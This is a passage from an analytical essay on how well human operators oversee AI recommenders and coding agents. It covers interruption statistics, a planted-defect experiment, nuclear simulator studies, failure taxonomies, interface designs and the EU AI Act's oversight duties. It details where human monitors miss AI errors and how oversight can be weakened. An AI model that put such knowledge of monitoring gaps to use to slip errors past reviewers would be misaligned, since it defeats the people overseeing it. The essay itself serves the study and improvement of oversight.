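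Many interruptions also aren't about catching mistakes. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 19% of cases, users had enough help to continue, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Anthropic used Claude to classify these reasons. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, though that is worrying only if many of those turns contain errors.

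The fall in staff interventions is just as ambiguous. If the agent made six mistakes per session and staff caught 90% of them, they would intervene 5.4 times. A fall to 3.3 could mean that the agent now made fewer than four mistakes and staff still caught 90%, or that it still made six and staff caught only 55%. The higher success rate favours the first explanation, but Claude also judged which sessions succeeded, and it could have missed the same errors as the staff.

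Anthropic concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The conclusion may still be right, since users can approve actions without reading them, but counts of approvals and interruptions can't show whether it is without a count of the errors users missed.

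Users who know more about a task delegate more of it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a novice's prompt typically led to five actions by the agent, while an expert's led to twelve. Novices achieved a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. Long stretches of unsupervised work therefore don't necessarily mean that the user understands little. But the study rated expertise partly by what users asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it, so it isn't independent evidence that experts oversee agents better.

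### Activity without assessment

An experiment with planted errors can supply what these field data lack. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed them despite containing a defect. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

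In one task, the agent wrote code to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The table shows how far participants got in the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Some check beyond the required one | 65 |
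| A check aimed at a specific risk in the task | 40 |
| A result that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Defect recognised | 30 |
| Defect fixed | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28, or 39%. They made an additional check in 92% of the tasks, so their oversight would have looked diligent in a log that recorded only whether they had made one. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it, much like the engineering students who opened the right readings without taking them in.

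Participants' confidence ratings did not reveal the missed defects either. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but mainly when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks.

The amount of typing and mouse movement did not distinguish participants who fixed a defect from those who missed it. Those who fixed one spent longer on the task (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8) and a larger share of that time not typing. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that they may have been reading or thinking. However, anyone who finds a defect also has to fix it and test the result, which probably explains some of the extra time.

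A recent visible failure may briefly make people check more carefully. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The effect is uncertain because only six people were in the second group and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. If it is real, an operator's acceptance may reflect careful assessment in one case and very little assessment two cases later.

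The experiment also bears on Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users may have better instincts for when to intervene. Self-rated Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. With 36 participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but its results are no reason to assume that someone who has approved thousands of an agent's actions has become better at judging them.

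## How far do findings from today's recommenders apply to more capable ones?

In the Python experiment, the agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks. A programmer whose agent errs once in a thousand tasks may check its code quite differently. Most of the evidence about operators is open to the same doubt, because the systems tested differ from stronger ones in more than their error rate.

### Scripts, students and single sessions

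Many experimental recommenders give scripted answers. The experimenters decided in advance what the Mars landing computer and the space-capsule aid would recommend, and so chose the cases in which the advice was wrong. This lets them compare how different people respond to the same error, but a real system errs on the cases that are hard for it. If a stronger system errs mostly on cases that people also get wrong, its operators will correct far fewer errors than the space-capsule students did, because the students had a case that people could solve without the aid.

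The participants are often novices as well. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has paid for years of simulator research on how control room technology affects operators. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, reports two of these experiments. In the first, 45 university students with no experience of nuclear plants worked through emergency procedures for a loss of power, each in a crew with two researchers who followed a script. In one run, the software needed the student's approval for each step, and in the other it went ahead unless the student overrode it within a set time. The software was wrong in two of the 25 steps.

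Students trusted both versions about equally, and in the second experiment their trust was only moderate. Watkins and colleagues interpret this as undertrust rather than complacency. But they point out that a single session shows only how trust begins, and that overtrust may become more of a problem as operators grow familiar with a system.

Much research on trust uses systems of moderate or low reliability, which Watkins and colleagues consider unlikely to be used in nuclear plants. A plant would probably not install their own software either, because it got two in 25 emergency steps wrong.

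Operators may also stay aware only because current systems leave them work to do. Suppose the targeting software can't read the time stamps on images from one satellite, so the analyst types them in and learns how old each image is. A later version that reads the stamps would remove this chore, but the analyst may then no longer know the images' ages. A study of the old version would not have shown that this knowledge depended on typing in the stamps.

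The second NRC experiment gives some idea of what happens when operators have little left to do. Students adjusted the output of a simulated plant with software that supported every step, and rated their workload at about 17 out of 100. They also had to watch a set of gauges without the software's help, and were only about 60% accurate, so their spare attention evidently did not go to the gauges. Brain recordings also suggested low alertness, although the students did most of their main tasks well.

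Students approved about 94% of the software's recommendations when they had to check the state of a control, but only about 47% when they had to watch an instrument for a change. If reliance differs this much between tasks in one session, a figure from one task is a poor guide to what operators will do when a stronger system takes over a different task.

A new system can look safer than it is while operators still check it out of habit. An analyst who has spent three years with software that is wrong one time in ten will probably keep opening the sources for a while after a much better version arrives. Suppose the analyst checks 90% of cases at the time of the upgrade, and this share falls by a tenth of its value each month. It will be 66% after three months and 25% after a year, so a study in the first few weeks would find careful checking that doesn't last. A similar change can happen over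 a generation. The Polish colonoscopy doctors had learned to search without the software, and doctors who have always had it may search differently.

These differences can distort the laboratory results in either direction, so we can't correct for them simply by assuming that the results are too optimistic or too pessimistic. Frequent errors probably keep participants more alert than operators of a dependable system would be, but novices may miss errors that an expert would notice at once.

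### Counting rare failures

Using a very reliable recommender in the experiment would remove one of these problems, but its failures would be so rare that researchers would need many participants to observe enough of them. If it is wrong in one case per 1,000 and each participant handles ten cases, seeing 30 failures would take about 30,000 cases, and therefore about 3,000 people.

| Error rate | People needed to see 30 failures | Chance that one person sees any failure |
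|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 65% |
| 1% | 300 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1% |

At the lowest error rate, about 2,970 of the 3,000 participants would never see the recommender fail. The number of failures varies by chance, so researchers would need about 4,000 people to have a 95% chance of observing at least 30 failures.

Thirty failures is also a small sample. If participants corrected half of them, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points each way. If people correct 50% of errors with one display and 40% with another, researchers would need nearly 400 failures with each display, or almost 80,000 people, to detect the difference.

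If experimenters plant extra failures so that one case in ten is wrong, 30 participants are enough. But participants then learn to expect errors and have good reason to check for them. In the earlier checking example, checking was worthwhile only at error rates above 0.625%, so a sensible participant would check every case in the experiment but none at work.

Some experimenters delay the automation's first failure until the end of the session, as Bowden and colleagues did with simulated air traffic. With 30 participants, this gives 30 responses to a first failure, all from people who have not learned to expect one. However, a short run of successes gives participants much less evidence of reliability than a long one. After nine correct recommendations in a row, the error rate could still be as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level, compared with about 0.06% after 5,000. Someone who has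 seen only nine therefore has good reason to be careful with the tenth. Experimenters can tell participants that the system hardly ever fails, but that may not affect them as months of experience would.

Researchers could also plant failures at different rates in different groups, such as one in 20, one in 50 and one in 200. Collecting 30 failures at each rate takes 600, 1,500 and 6,000 cases. If people correct about the same share of failures at the two lower rates, that is some reason to expect a similar share at one in 1,000. If the share is still falling at one in 200, the share measured there is at best an upper limit for rarer failures.

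### Failures differ in kind

Planted failures also have to resemble the ones that operators will face. Skraaning and Jamieson, who ran the disputed experiment with nuclear crews, studied several airline accidents and in 2024 published a taxonomy of automation failures to encourage experimenters to use more realistic ones. They revised it in their reply to fifteen commentaries. The table gives its four categories with airline cases from Mumaw's commentary and an invented equivalent for the targeting analyst.

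| Category | Airline case | Targeting equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure: the automation loses a function or an input | Midwest Express 490: ice on the instruments left the crew without a reliable airspeed | The target list stops updating because a server has lost power |
| Systemic failure: the automation runs as built, but outside the conditions it suits, or it hides a fault | Air Transat 236: an automatic system masked the failure of a component | The software goes on ranking sites from old images after a satellite link fails |
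| Interaction breakdown: the operator can't see what the automation is doing | Asiana 214: the automation was in a mode the crew did not expect | The ranking switches from military value to ease of attack without any sign on the screen |
| Human or organisational slip: someone misuses or misunderstands the automation | Eastern 401: someone switched off an automatic function by accident | A filter left on by the previous shift hides part of the map |

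Experimenters have used these categories very unevenly. Kanaan and Donmez classified 93 failures from research on automated road vehicles, counting 82 as interaction breakdowns, and found only two studies with a systemic failure. Yet systemic failures are probably the most relevant to a strong recommender, because the output looks normal. Cummings, another commentator, described a computer vision system whose reasoning overrode what its sensors had detected because it did not fit the system's expectations. An operator reading the output would have seen no sign of trouble.

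Loft raised a different problem. Most experiments, including Loft's own, give each participant a fixed number of failures at random moments, so participants can learn only how often the automation fails. In aviation and defence, Loft has watched operators learn the circumstances in which a system tends to fail and step in when they arise. If that is typical, laboratory results may understate what experienced operators can do. This is reassuring mainly for systems that fail often enough for operators to learn the pattern.

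The taxonomy is also a limited guide to stronger systems because it groups failures by what goes wrong in the machine, not by what the operator experiences. Two failures in different categories may look identical on the screen. Endsley objected that no evidence shows operators respond differently to each category. Skraaning and Jamieson accept this and are now testing how nuclear crews respond to systemic failures. Until they have results, researchers can use the taxonomy to identify failures that experimenters have neglected, but not to predict which ones operators will miss.

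Several commentators wanted the taxonomy to cover more of the organisation around the machine, and some feared that the fourth category would encourage people to blame operators. Skraaning and Jamieson reworded parts of it and replied that most of its entries already named causes such as poor training and excessive workload. They refused to call every bad outcome an automation failure, because a category that broad would leave experimenters with nothing definite to test. That seems right for their purpose, although an accident investigator would have good reason to want a broader definition.

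None of the fifteen commentaries defended the usual laboratory failures as realistic. That is only weak evidence that the commentators considered them unrealistic, but several, including Endsley, the pair's most persistent critic, explicitly agreed that experimenters should use more representative failures.

The share of errors that operators catch may not carry over to a more capable recommender, because upgrades may remove some kinds of error sooner than others. Suppose a recommender makes ten errors in 1,000 cases. Eight are obvious, such as a garbled entry, and two look like good advice. An operator who catches 95% of the obvious errors and 20% of the others catches 80% overall. If the next version makes only one error of each kind, the same operator catches about 58%. The operator is just as careful as before, but the errors that look like good advice now make up half the total instead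 of a fifth.

### Strong systems, simple mistakes

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether a strong system's remaining errors are subtle. It tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions. Each model answered every question six times, without tools such as web search. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

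| Model | A single answer is right | All 16 answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Some of this drop is inevitable, since one mistake in 16 answers fails a family. The location of the mistakes is a bigger problem for operators. Among the 12 best models, 61–85% of the families with any mistake had mistakes in exactly one version, while the model answered the other three correctly every time. Someone who had seen only those three would expect the model to get the fourth right too. Failing one version also hardly predicted failing the others, so an operator who tries to learn a system's error boundary from the kinds of question it gets wrong may learn very little.

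The mistakes aren't random, though. Different models tended to fail the same version. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 did. There seems to be a boundary between the versions models can handle and the ones they can't, but it isn't where a person would expect.

People and models also did worst on different kinds of question. On the full set of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics and rule-following (76% right) and best on reading pictures (84%). On the questions kept for the test, the models did best on mathematics and rule-following (98%) and worst on pictures (83%). Because the two sets of questions differ, only the order of the categories can be compared, not the percentages. About three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from visual perception errors, mainly miscounting objects or misjudging a position or direction, and many were off by one.

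An analyst who has just watched the software work out a complicated strike plan may not think to recount the vehicles in the photograph, and a count of seven looks as plausible as the correct eight. But the analyst can count them, which partly answers the worry that a superior recommender will leave only errors its operator can't judge. Checking the basic facts may remain useful even when the system is much better at working out what they mean, provided that the operator still looks.

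These results do not show how often such errors occur at work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of the models used for selection had got wrong and at least three of four people had answered correctly, so the test exaggerates the contrast between models and people. Even after this selection, individual people were right only 90.8% of the time, less often than the five best models on a single try. The study did not test people repeatedly on the same question or on its other versions, so it does not show that people are more consistent than models.

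The results may also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right in 49.7% of families, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 73.7%.

### Studies that could support a forecast

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University varied the quality of AI advice from excellent to very poor and measured how 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses responded. According to Ohio State News, each participant assessed ten patients in a remote monitoring scenario. For each patient, they saw a chart of vital signs, laboratory results and other details, and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would need emergency care. Sometimes they had no AI help, and other times they saw the AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, its annotations of the relevant data, or both.

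Good performance meant high concern for the patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the rest. More accurate predictions improved performance by 50–60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, which would make sense if participants were more worried about the stable patients than about the ones in danger. The annotations had little effect, even when they did not support the prediction. Rayo said that the red bar showing the prediction overwhelmed any effect the annotations had. Neither the nurses nor the AI did better in every case, so the nurses had something to contribute when the AI was wrong.

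A curve like this is more useful for forecasting than an average. Suppose good predictions improve performance by 55% and terrible ones reduce it by 100%. Gains and losses would cancel out if about 35% of predictions were terrible, but a system that made terrible predictions 1% of the time would improve performance by about 53% on average.

But the estimate assumes that people respond to a terrible prediction in the same way however rare it is. With only ten cases, participants had little time to learn how reliable the system was, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to a bad prediction after a thousand good ones. Since they followed bad predictions so readily, long experience with a better system would probably make them even more likely to do so. The 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether nursing experience offers any protection.

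Researchers could also give people the same task with successive models. The errors would then be real, and a three-group design could measure how long old habits last.

| Group | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| No upgrade | Old model | Old model |
| Upgrade | Old model | New model |
| New from the start | New model | New model |

In the second month, the last two groups use the same model but have learned different habits. If the upgrade group checks more, some of the difference probably comes from its month with the weaker model, and some from being less familiar with the new one. Following both groups until the gap closes would show how long a trial has to run before its results are useful.

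Such a study could not show which feature of the new model changed people's behaviour, because a new model may not only make fewer errors but also make different kinds of errors and explain itself differently. A newer or larger model is also not always more reliable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon was more consistent than its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon. Researchers would have to measure each model's accuracy on the task itself, and even then a trend across three models might not hold for a fourth.

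Long studies in real workplaces avoid the sampling problem. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, 30 operators who each handle 1,000 cases will together meet about 30 errors. At two minutes a case, that is about 33 hours of work each. These operators also have real responsibilities, other work to do and time to form habits. But it is hard to find out which recommendations were wrong, because the errors that operators miss are also the least likely to be discovered later. A missed cancer may take years to appear, and nobody may ever inspect the site of a strike. Employers also change the software and the workload during a study, as happened with both the coding agent and the colonoscopies. Researchers could plant a few errors in live work so that they knew which recommendations were wrong, but someone would have to stop each one before it did any harm.

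Comparing experts with novices tests whether results from students hold for working operators. The NRC draws on controlled experiments with licensed operators at the Halden research project, a database of licensed operators' training sessions, and published studies of novices. It also studies students and formerly licensed operators at its own test facility.

*Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 students with 18 expert operators on the same touchscreen simulator, and with 30 more experts on a simulator with conventional panels. The researchers had simplified the control room and procedures so that students would have about the same mental workload as operators. Students and experts using the touchscreen did not differ significantly on the main workload questionnaire. The two groups of experts differed more. One of the 18 on the touchscreen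 reported a high overall workload, compared with 12 of the 30 on the conventional panels. The group using conventional panels also followed a longer procedure.

This is fair evidence that students can stand in for operators in studies of how demanding a simple procedure feels, but it doesn't prove that the two groups are equivalent. With samples of 71 and 18, a difference had to be at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experts also reported lower demands on a few scales of a second questionnaire, such as judging positions and quantities. The researchers had tried to make the workloads similar, so the similarity is partly a result of the study's design.

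*Human Performance Test Facility Volume 5* (Dickerson and Hughes Green, 2025) reanalysed data from students and former operators and found that both groups rated their workload lower than physiological measures suggested. Expertise therefore doesn't make self-ratings of workload reliable.

None of these comparisons tests whether students and operators notice the same mistakes or trust a recommender to the same degree, and Watkins and colleagues say the question of trust remains open. They do make a good argument for studying novices, which is that when a plant adopts a new design, even its licensed operators have no experience with it. Operators will also have no experience with each much stronger recommender when it is introduced. But they will still know how the plant behaves, and may reject a bad recommendation for reasons a student would not think of.

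## Which designs help operators keep forming their own assessment?

An operator who knows how a plant behaves can use that knowledge to catch a bad recommendation only if they think about the plant before accepting it. Designers can encourage this by withholding, delaying or explaining the recommendation. They can also train operators on failures or direct their gaze to what they have missed.

### Withholding the verdict

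Pilots who can't land at their destination have to choose another airport, sometimes within minutes. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested four versions of a program that helps with this choice, each on eight professional pilots in a flight simulator. Every version listed the nearby airports with their runways, weather and distance. The first had no AI. The second recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The third made no recommendations but marked possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red throughout the flight. The fourth marked possible problems in the same way during normal flight and recommended airports in an emergency.

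In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The program favoured Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for traffic, and many other flights would be heading there too. The researchers had told pilots that the program used only the information shown in its table. The last column of the table below comes from a different scenario, an engine failure, and compares each version with the one that had no AI.

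| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved after engine failure |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

The recommendations probably stopped some pilots from thinking about traffic. Only two pilots in the group given recommendations thought of it, and both had ignored the recommendations at first. The evidence that hints are safer is much weaker. With eight pilots per group, a difference between six and four, or even six and three, could easily be chance.

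The hints also biased pilots, because a coloured mark implies a judgement. The program marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Pilots without AI dismissed the wet runway in a few words or did not mention it, but many who saw the red mark found it hard to ignore, even though they considered the runway safe.

Hints did not slow pilots' decisions in this experiment. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although this difference was only marginally significant. Many of the pilots with hints had already picked Casablanca for an urgent landing, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Planning ahead helped less when pilots first had to spend several minutes dealing with a failed engine, or when the emergency was not the kind they had prepared for. The experiment did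 not measure workload, which could rise if pilots must watch another screen in normal flight.

As a recommender improves, withholding its recommendations altogether leads to more missed good decisions. If pilots with hints choose well in 90% of cases and the recommender does so in 99%, pilots who get only hints make nine fewer good decisions in every hundred than they would by following the recommendations. Giving hints first and the recommendation later avoids that loss. This design resembles the Mars landing experiments, in which participants who saw the landing conditions first were better at rejecting wrong advice. But pilots may stop planning ahead once the recommendations have been right for years.

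A program can also leave the diagnosis to a doctor and comment only on the options the doctor proposes. In *Can Less Be More?* (2025), de Vries, Franke and Schrills compared this approach with a program that recommended and defended a single diagnosis and treatment. Eleven doctors and ten medical students used both versions to assess forearm fractures in children. The advice was scripted and was wrong in 3 of the 12 cases.

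The data don't establish the researchers' suggestion that only the students tended to over-rely on the less automated version. When the advice was wrong, the difference between doctors and students was not significant (p = 0.21), and neither group's change was reliably different from zero. The paper is also inconsistent about which version a positive score favours, so it is somewhat unclear which one served the students better.

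The suggestion is still plausible, because someone who never thinks of the right diagnosis gets little help from a program that only gives feedback on their ideas. This problem would grow as recommenders improve, because they will more often be able to produce a correct answer that the operator would not have proposed.

### Asking for a judgement first

Some designs show the recommendation only after the operator has recorded a decision. In their review of earlier experiments, Zhang and colleagues describe such designs as effective but unpopular, partly because people get no help with that first decision. Several of the pilots they studied suggested the idea themselves. One compared it to good cockpit practice, in which the captain lets the first officer name an airport first, because first officers tend to agree with a choice the captain has already stated.

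The veterinary radiologists who diagnosed before seeing the AI's assessment rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones, which is the main drawback of this design. Judging first also takes time, and this drawback grows as the recommender improves. Suppose each decision is a plain yes or no, the operator is right 90% of the time whether or not the recommender is right, and a first judgement takes three minutes. In 1,000 cases, the operator and the recommender would disagree as follows.

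| | 80% reliable recommender | 99% reliable recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 260 | 108 |
| Operator is right | 180 | 9 |
| Recommender is right | 80 | 99 |
| Operator's time per error exposed | 17 minutes | 5.6 hours |

The operator still disagrees with nine of the better recommender's ten errors. But the operator is wrong in 11 of every 12 disagreements, so disagreeing is a poor reason to overrule the software, though it does justify looking again, perhaps with a colleague.

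An employer could instead ask for a first judgement in a random tenth of cases, which would take 5 hours rather than 50. It would expose only about one of the ten errors, but it would keep operators in practice and give the employer a record of what they think before they see the advice.

### Explaining the verdict

An explanation is meant to help an operator see when a recommendation rests on a mistake, but it may just make the recommendation more persuasive. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people decided whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time.

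People who found the AI more transparent changed their answers to match it more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The two associations were almost identical, at 0.174 and 0.173. The figure for wrong advice combines three effects:

−0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173

Other things being equal, people who found the AI transparent were less likely to adopt its wrong answers (the direct effect). But they also thought it more competent (0.211) and held it more responsible for the outcome (0.217), and both beliefs were associated with adopting more wrong answers.

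This is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems. The study randomly assigned explanations, but could not assign how transparent participants found the AI. Receiving explanations had a correlation of only 0.105 with adopting wrong answers, which could be chance in a sample of 200. Participants also rated the AI after finishing the task, so those who had followed its advice may have called it transparent to make sense of their behaviour.

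The AI's low accuracy matters too. On a yes-or-no question, advice that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. Suppose an explanation makes operators accept an extra 5% of all recommendations, whether right or wrong. Over 1,000 cases with that AI, they would accept 25 more right answers and 25 more wrong ones. With a recommender that is right 99% of the time, they would accept an average of 49.5 more right answers and 0.5 more wrong ones. Their decisions would improve, although they might not understand the cases any better.

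Displaying the recommender's confidence looks more promising. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which it helped people rely on advice at the right times. But it works only if the confidence matches the recommender's accuracy, and the model that Xu and colleagues tested was about as confident when wrong as when right. Greater accuracy does not solve this unless the recommender's confidence also becomes a better guide to its remaining errors.

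Only three of the 32 pilots asked why the program recommended a particular airport, but 17 wanted to know exactly what it took into account, such as whether the flight time included the approach and whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Answers to such questions show operators what is left to assess, so they should stay useful however good the recommender becomes. A general notice may not be enough, since the pilots who overlooked the traffic had already heard what the program left out. A note beside the recommendation saying that the program had not checked traffic at Hanover would probably work better.

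### Practising on failures

Trainers can show operators examples of wrong recommendations before they meet one at work. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported in 2008 that trainees who had experienced failures of a diagnostic aid were less complacent about checking it afterwards, though not perfectly careful. In the later space-capsule experiment, students who had seen an early failure were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. De Vries and colleagues cite research on hiring by Kupfer and colleagues, in which people who knew that the system could make mistakes reviewed its recommendations more deeply.

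This training takes little time compared with checking every case, but it may make operators reject more good advice. A fair test would therefore count the good advice they reject as well as the errors they miss.

Operators need more training as real errors become rare. An operator who handles 20 cases a day with a recommender that errs once in 10,000 cases will see an error about every two years. One simulated failure a month would give them more than twenty in that time. However, trainers would have to revise the exercises after each upgrade, since the new version may err on different kinds of cases.

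### Steering attention

*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) used an eye tracker to decide when a person needed a prompt. Twenty-five students, most with military training, commanded simulated missions to protect a convoy while watching several large screens. For example, if a drone was lost and the student had not looked at the relevant part of the screen within three seconds, the system showed a message, a change of colour or a blinking box. Each student did one mission with these prompts and one without.

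Students scored significantly higher with the prompts on a scale that combined the convoy's condition, the time taken and the number of late strikes reported. But the benefit appeared only among those who did the mission first without prompts and then with them. The prompts may still have helped both groups equally, because practice could produce this pattern. If the prompts add five points and practice adds five, students who get the prompts second will improve by ten, while those who get them first will score the same both times.

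How the prompts helped is less clear. Twenty-two of the 25 students (88%) said they had not noticed them. The study did not test situation awareness directly, and students did not decide significantly faster after an interruption. The prompts seem to have had few drawbacks. Nobody reported finding them annoying, although calibration problems spoiled two students' results.

An eye tracker in a recommender could check whether an analyst had looked at a satellite image's date before approving a target, though not whether they had taken it in. This check would be as easy with a system that errs once in a thousand cases as with one that errs once in ten. But the software has to identify which facts deserve attention, so it can't direct an analyst to one it has failed to identify.

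### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these aims a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that people may follow the output without thinking or trust it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

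Awareness is a modest goal, since the space-capsule students knew that their aid could be wrong and many still followed its wrong diagnosis. Article 14 sets no limit on how many errors overseers may miss or how much good advice they may reject. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, requiring two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

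These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The Act also exempts purely military systems, so it would not protect anyone on the targeting analyst's list.

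Organisations that use high-risk systems have a matching duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

### Why naming a reviewer is not enough

Even a qualified reviewer may have no realistic way to oversee an AI. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases.

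Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for effective oversight, which Faas and colleagues also use. Overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. An organisation chart can document the first, but the others depend on the information overseers get, their working hours and how their job is designed. A tired reviewer with full authority but only 15 seconds per case lacks at least two of the four.

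In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that a reviewer can introduce new errors, create an illusion of control, or take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. Their framework covers whether overseers have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly, and can intervene in time.

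The researchers turned these questions into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight, so each might leave the work to the other. The exercise shows that the template can reveal gaps in a plan, but not that organisations using it catch more errors. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that compliance is hard to test.

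Their definition suggests a test. A hospital could run 1,000 past cases with known outcomes through its recommender, first alone and then with reviewers who have no more time than usual. If 95% of the decisions are right without reviewers and 93% are right with them, the reviewers have made the decisions less accurate, however well qualified they are. The hospital would then need to check whether they had at least prevented the most harmful mistakes.

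### The case for less review

If the recommender is far more accurate than its operators, an employer might do better to limit overrides, for example by requiring a colleague's agreement. The operator in the joint-accuracy table corrects half of the wrong recommendations and wrongly overrides 5% of the right ones. The table below shows the results for 10,000 cases with a 99% reliable recommender, assuming the colleague has the same rates and judges independently.

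| Rule | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| The operator alone can override | 50 | 495 | 94.6% |
| A colleague must agree | 25 | 25 | 99.0% |

The colleague would have to review only the 545 cases in which the operator wanted to override. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrongful override, requiring agreement is better than either of the other rules. If it is more than about 19 times as bad, the operator should be free to override alone. Requiring agreement also helps less if the two people tend to make the same mistakes.

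A single limit on all overrides would be a poor rule where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. For example, an army could let any analyst refuse a recommended strike but require a second person's agreement to add a target the software left out. Article 14 of the Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to override the output in any particular situation, "as appropriate and proportionate", so an outright ban on overrides would be hard to reconcile with it.

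Employers could also move people away from reviewing individual cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look for problems across many cases and then retrain the system, redesign it or restrict its use. Suppose screening software normally flags 5% of mammograms, or about 100 of the 2,000 that a region produces each week. If a fault raises this to 7%, the weekly total rises to about 140, well outside the usual variation of about 10 either way. A radiologist who reads 50 mammograms a day would see an average of 3.5 flags a day instead of 2.5, and would probably not find that unusual.

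The weekly total can't show which patients received a wrong result, or reveal a fault that leaves the number of flags unchanged, so someone would still have to check a sample of individual cases. Patients would also need a way to challenge a decision that no person had reviewed. Radiologists who stop reading mammograms will lose practice, so the hospital would have to keep enough of them reading to take over if the software failed, or accept that screening would stop until the software was repaired.
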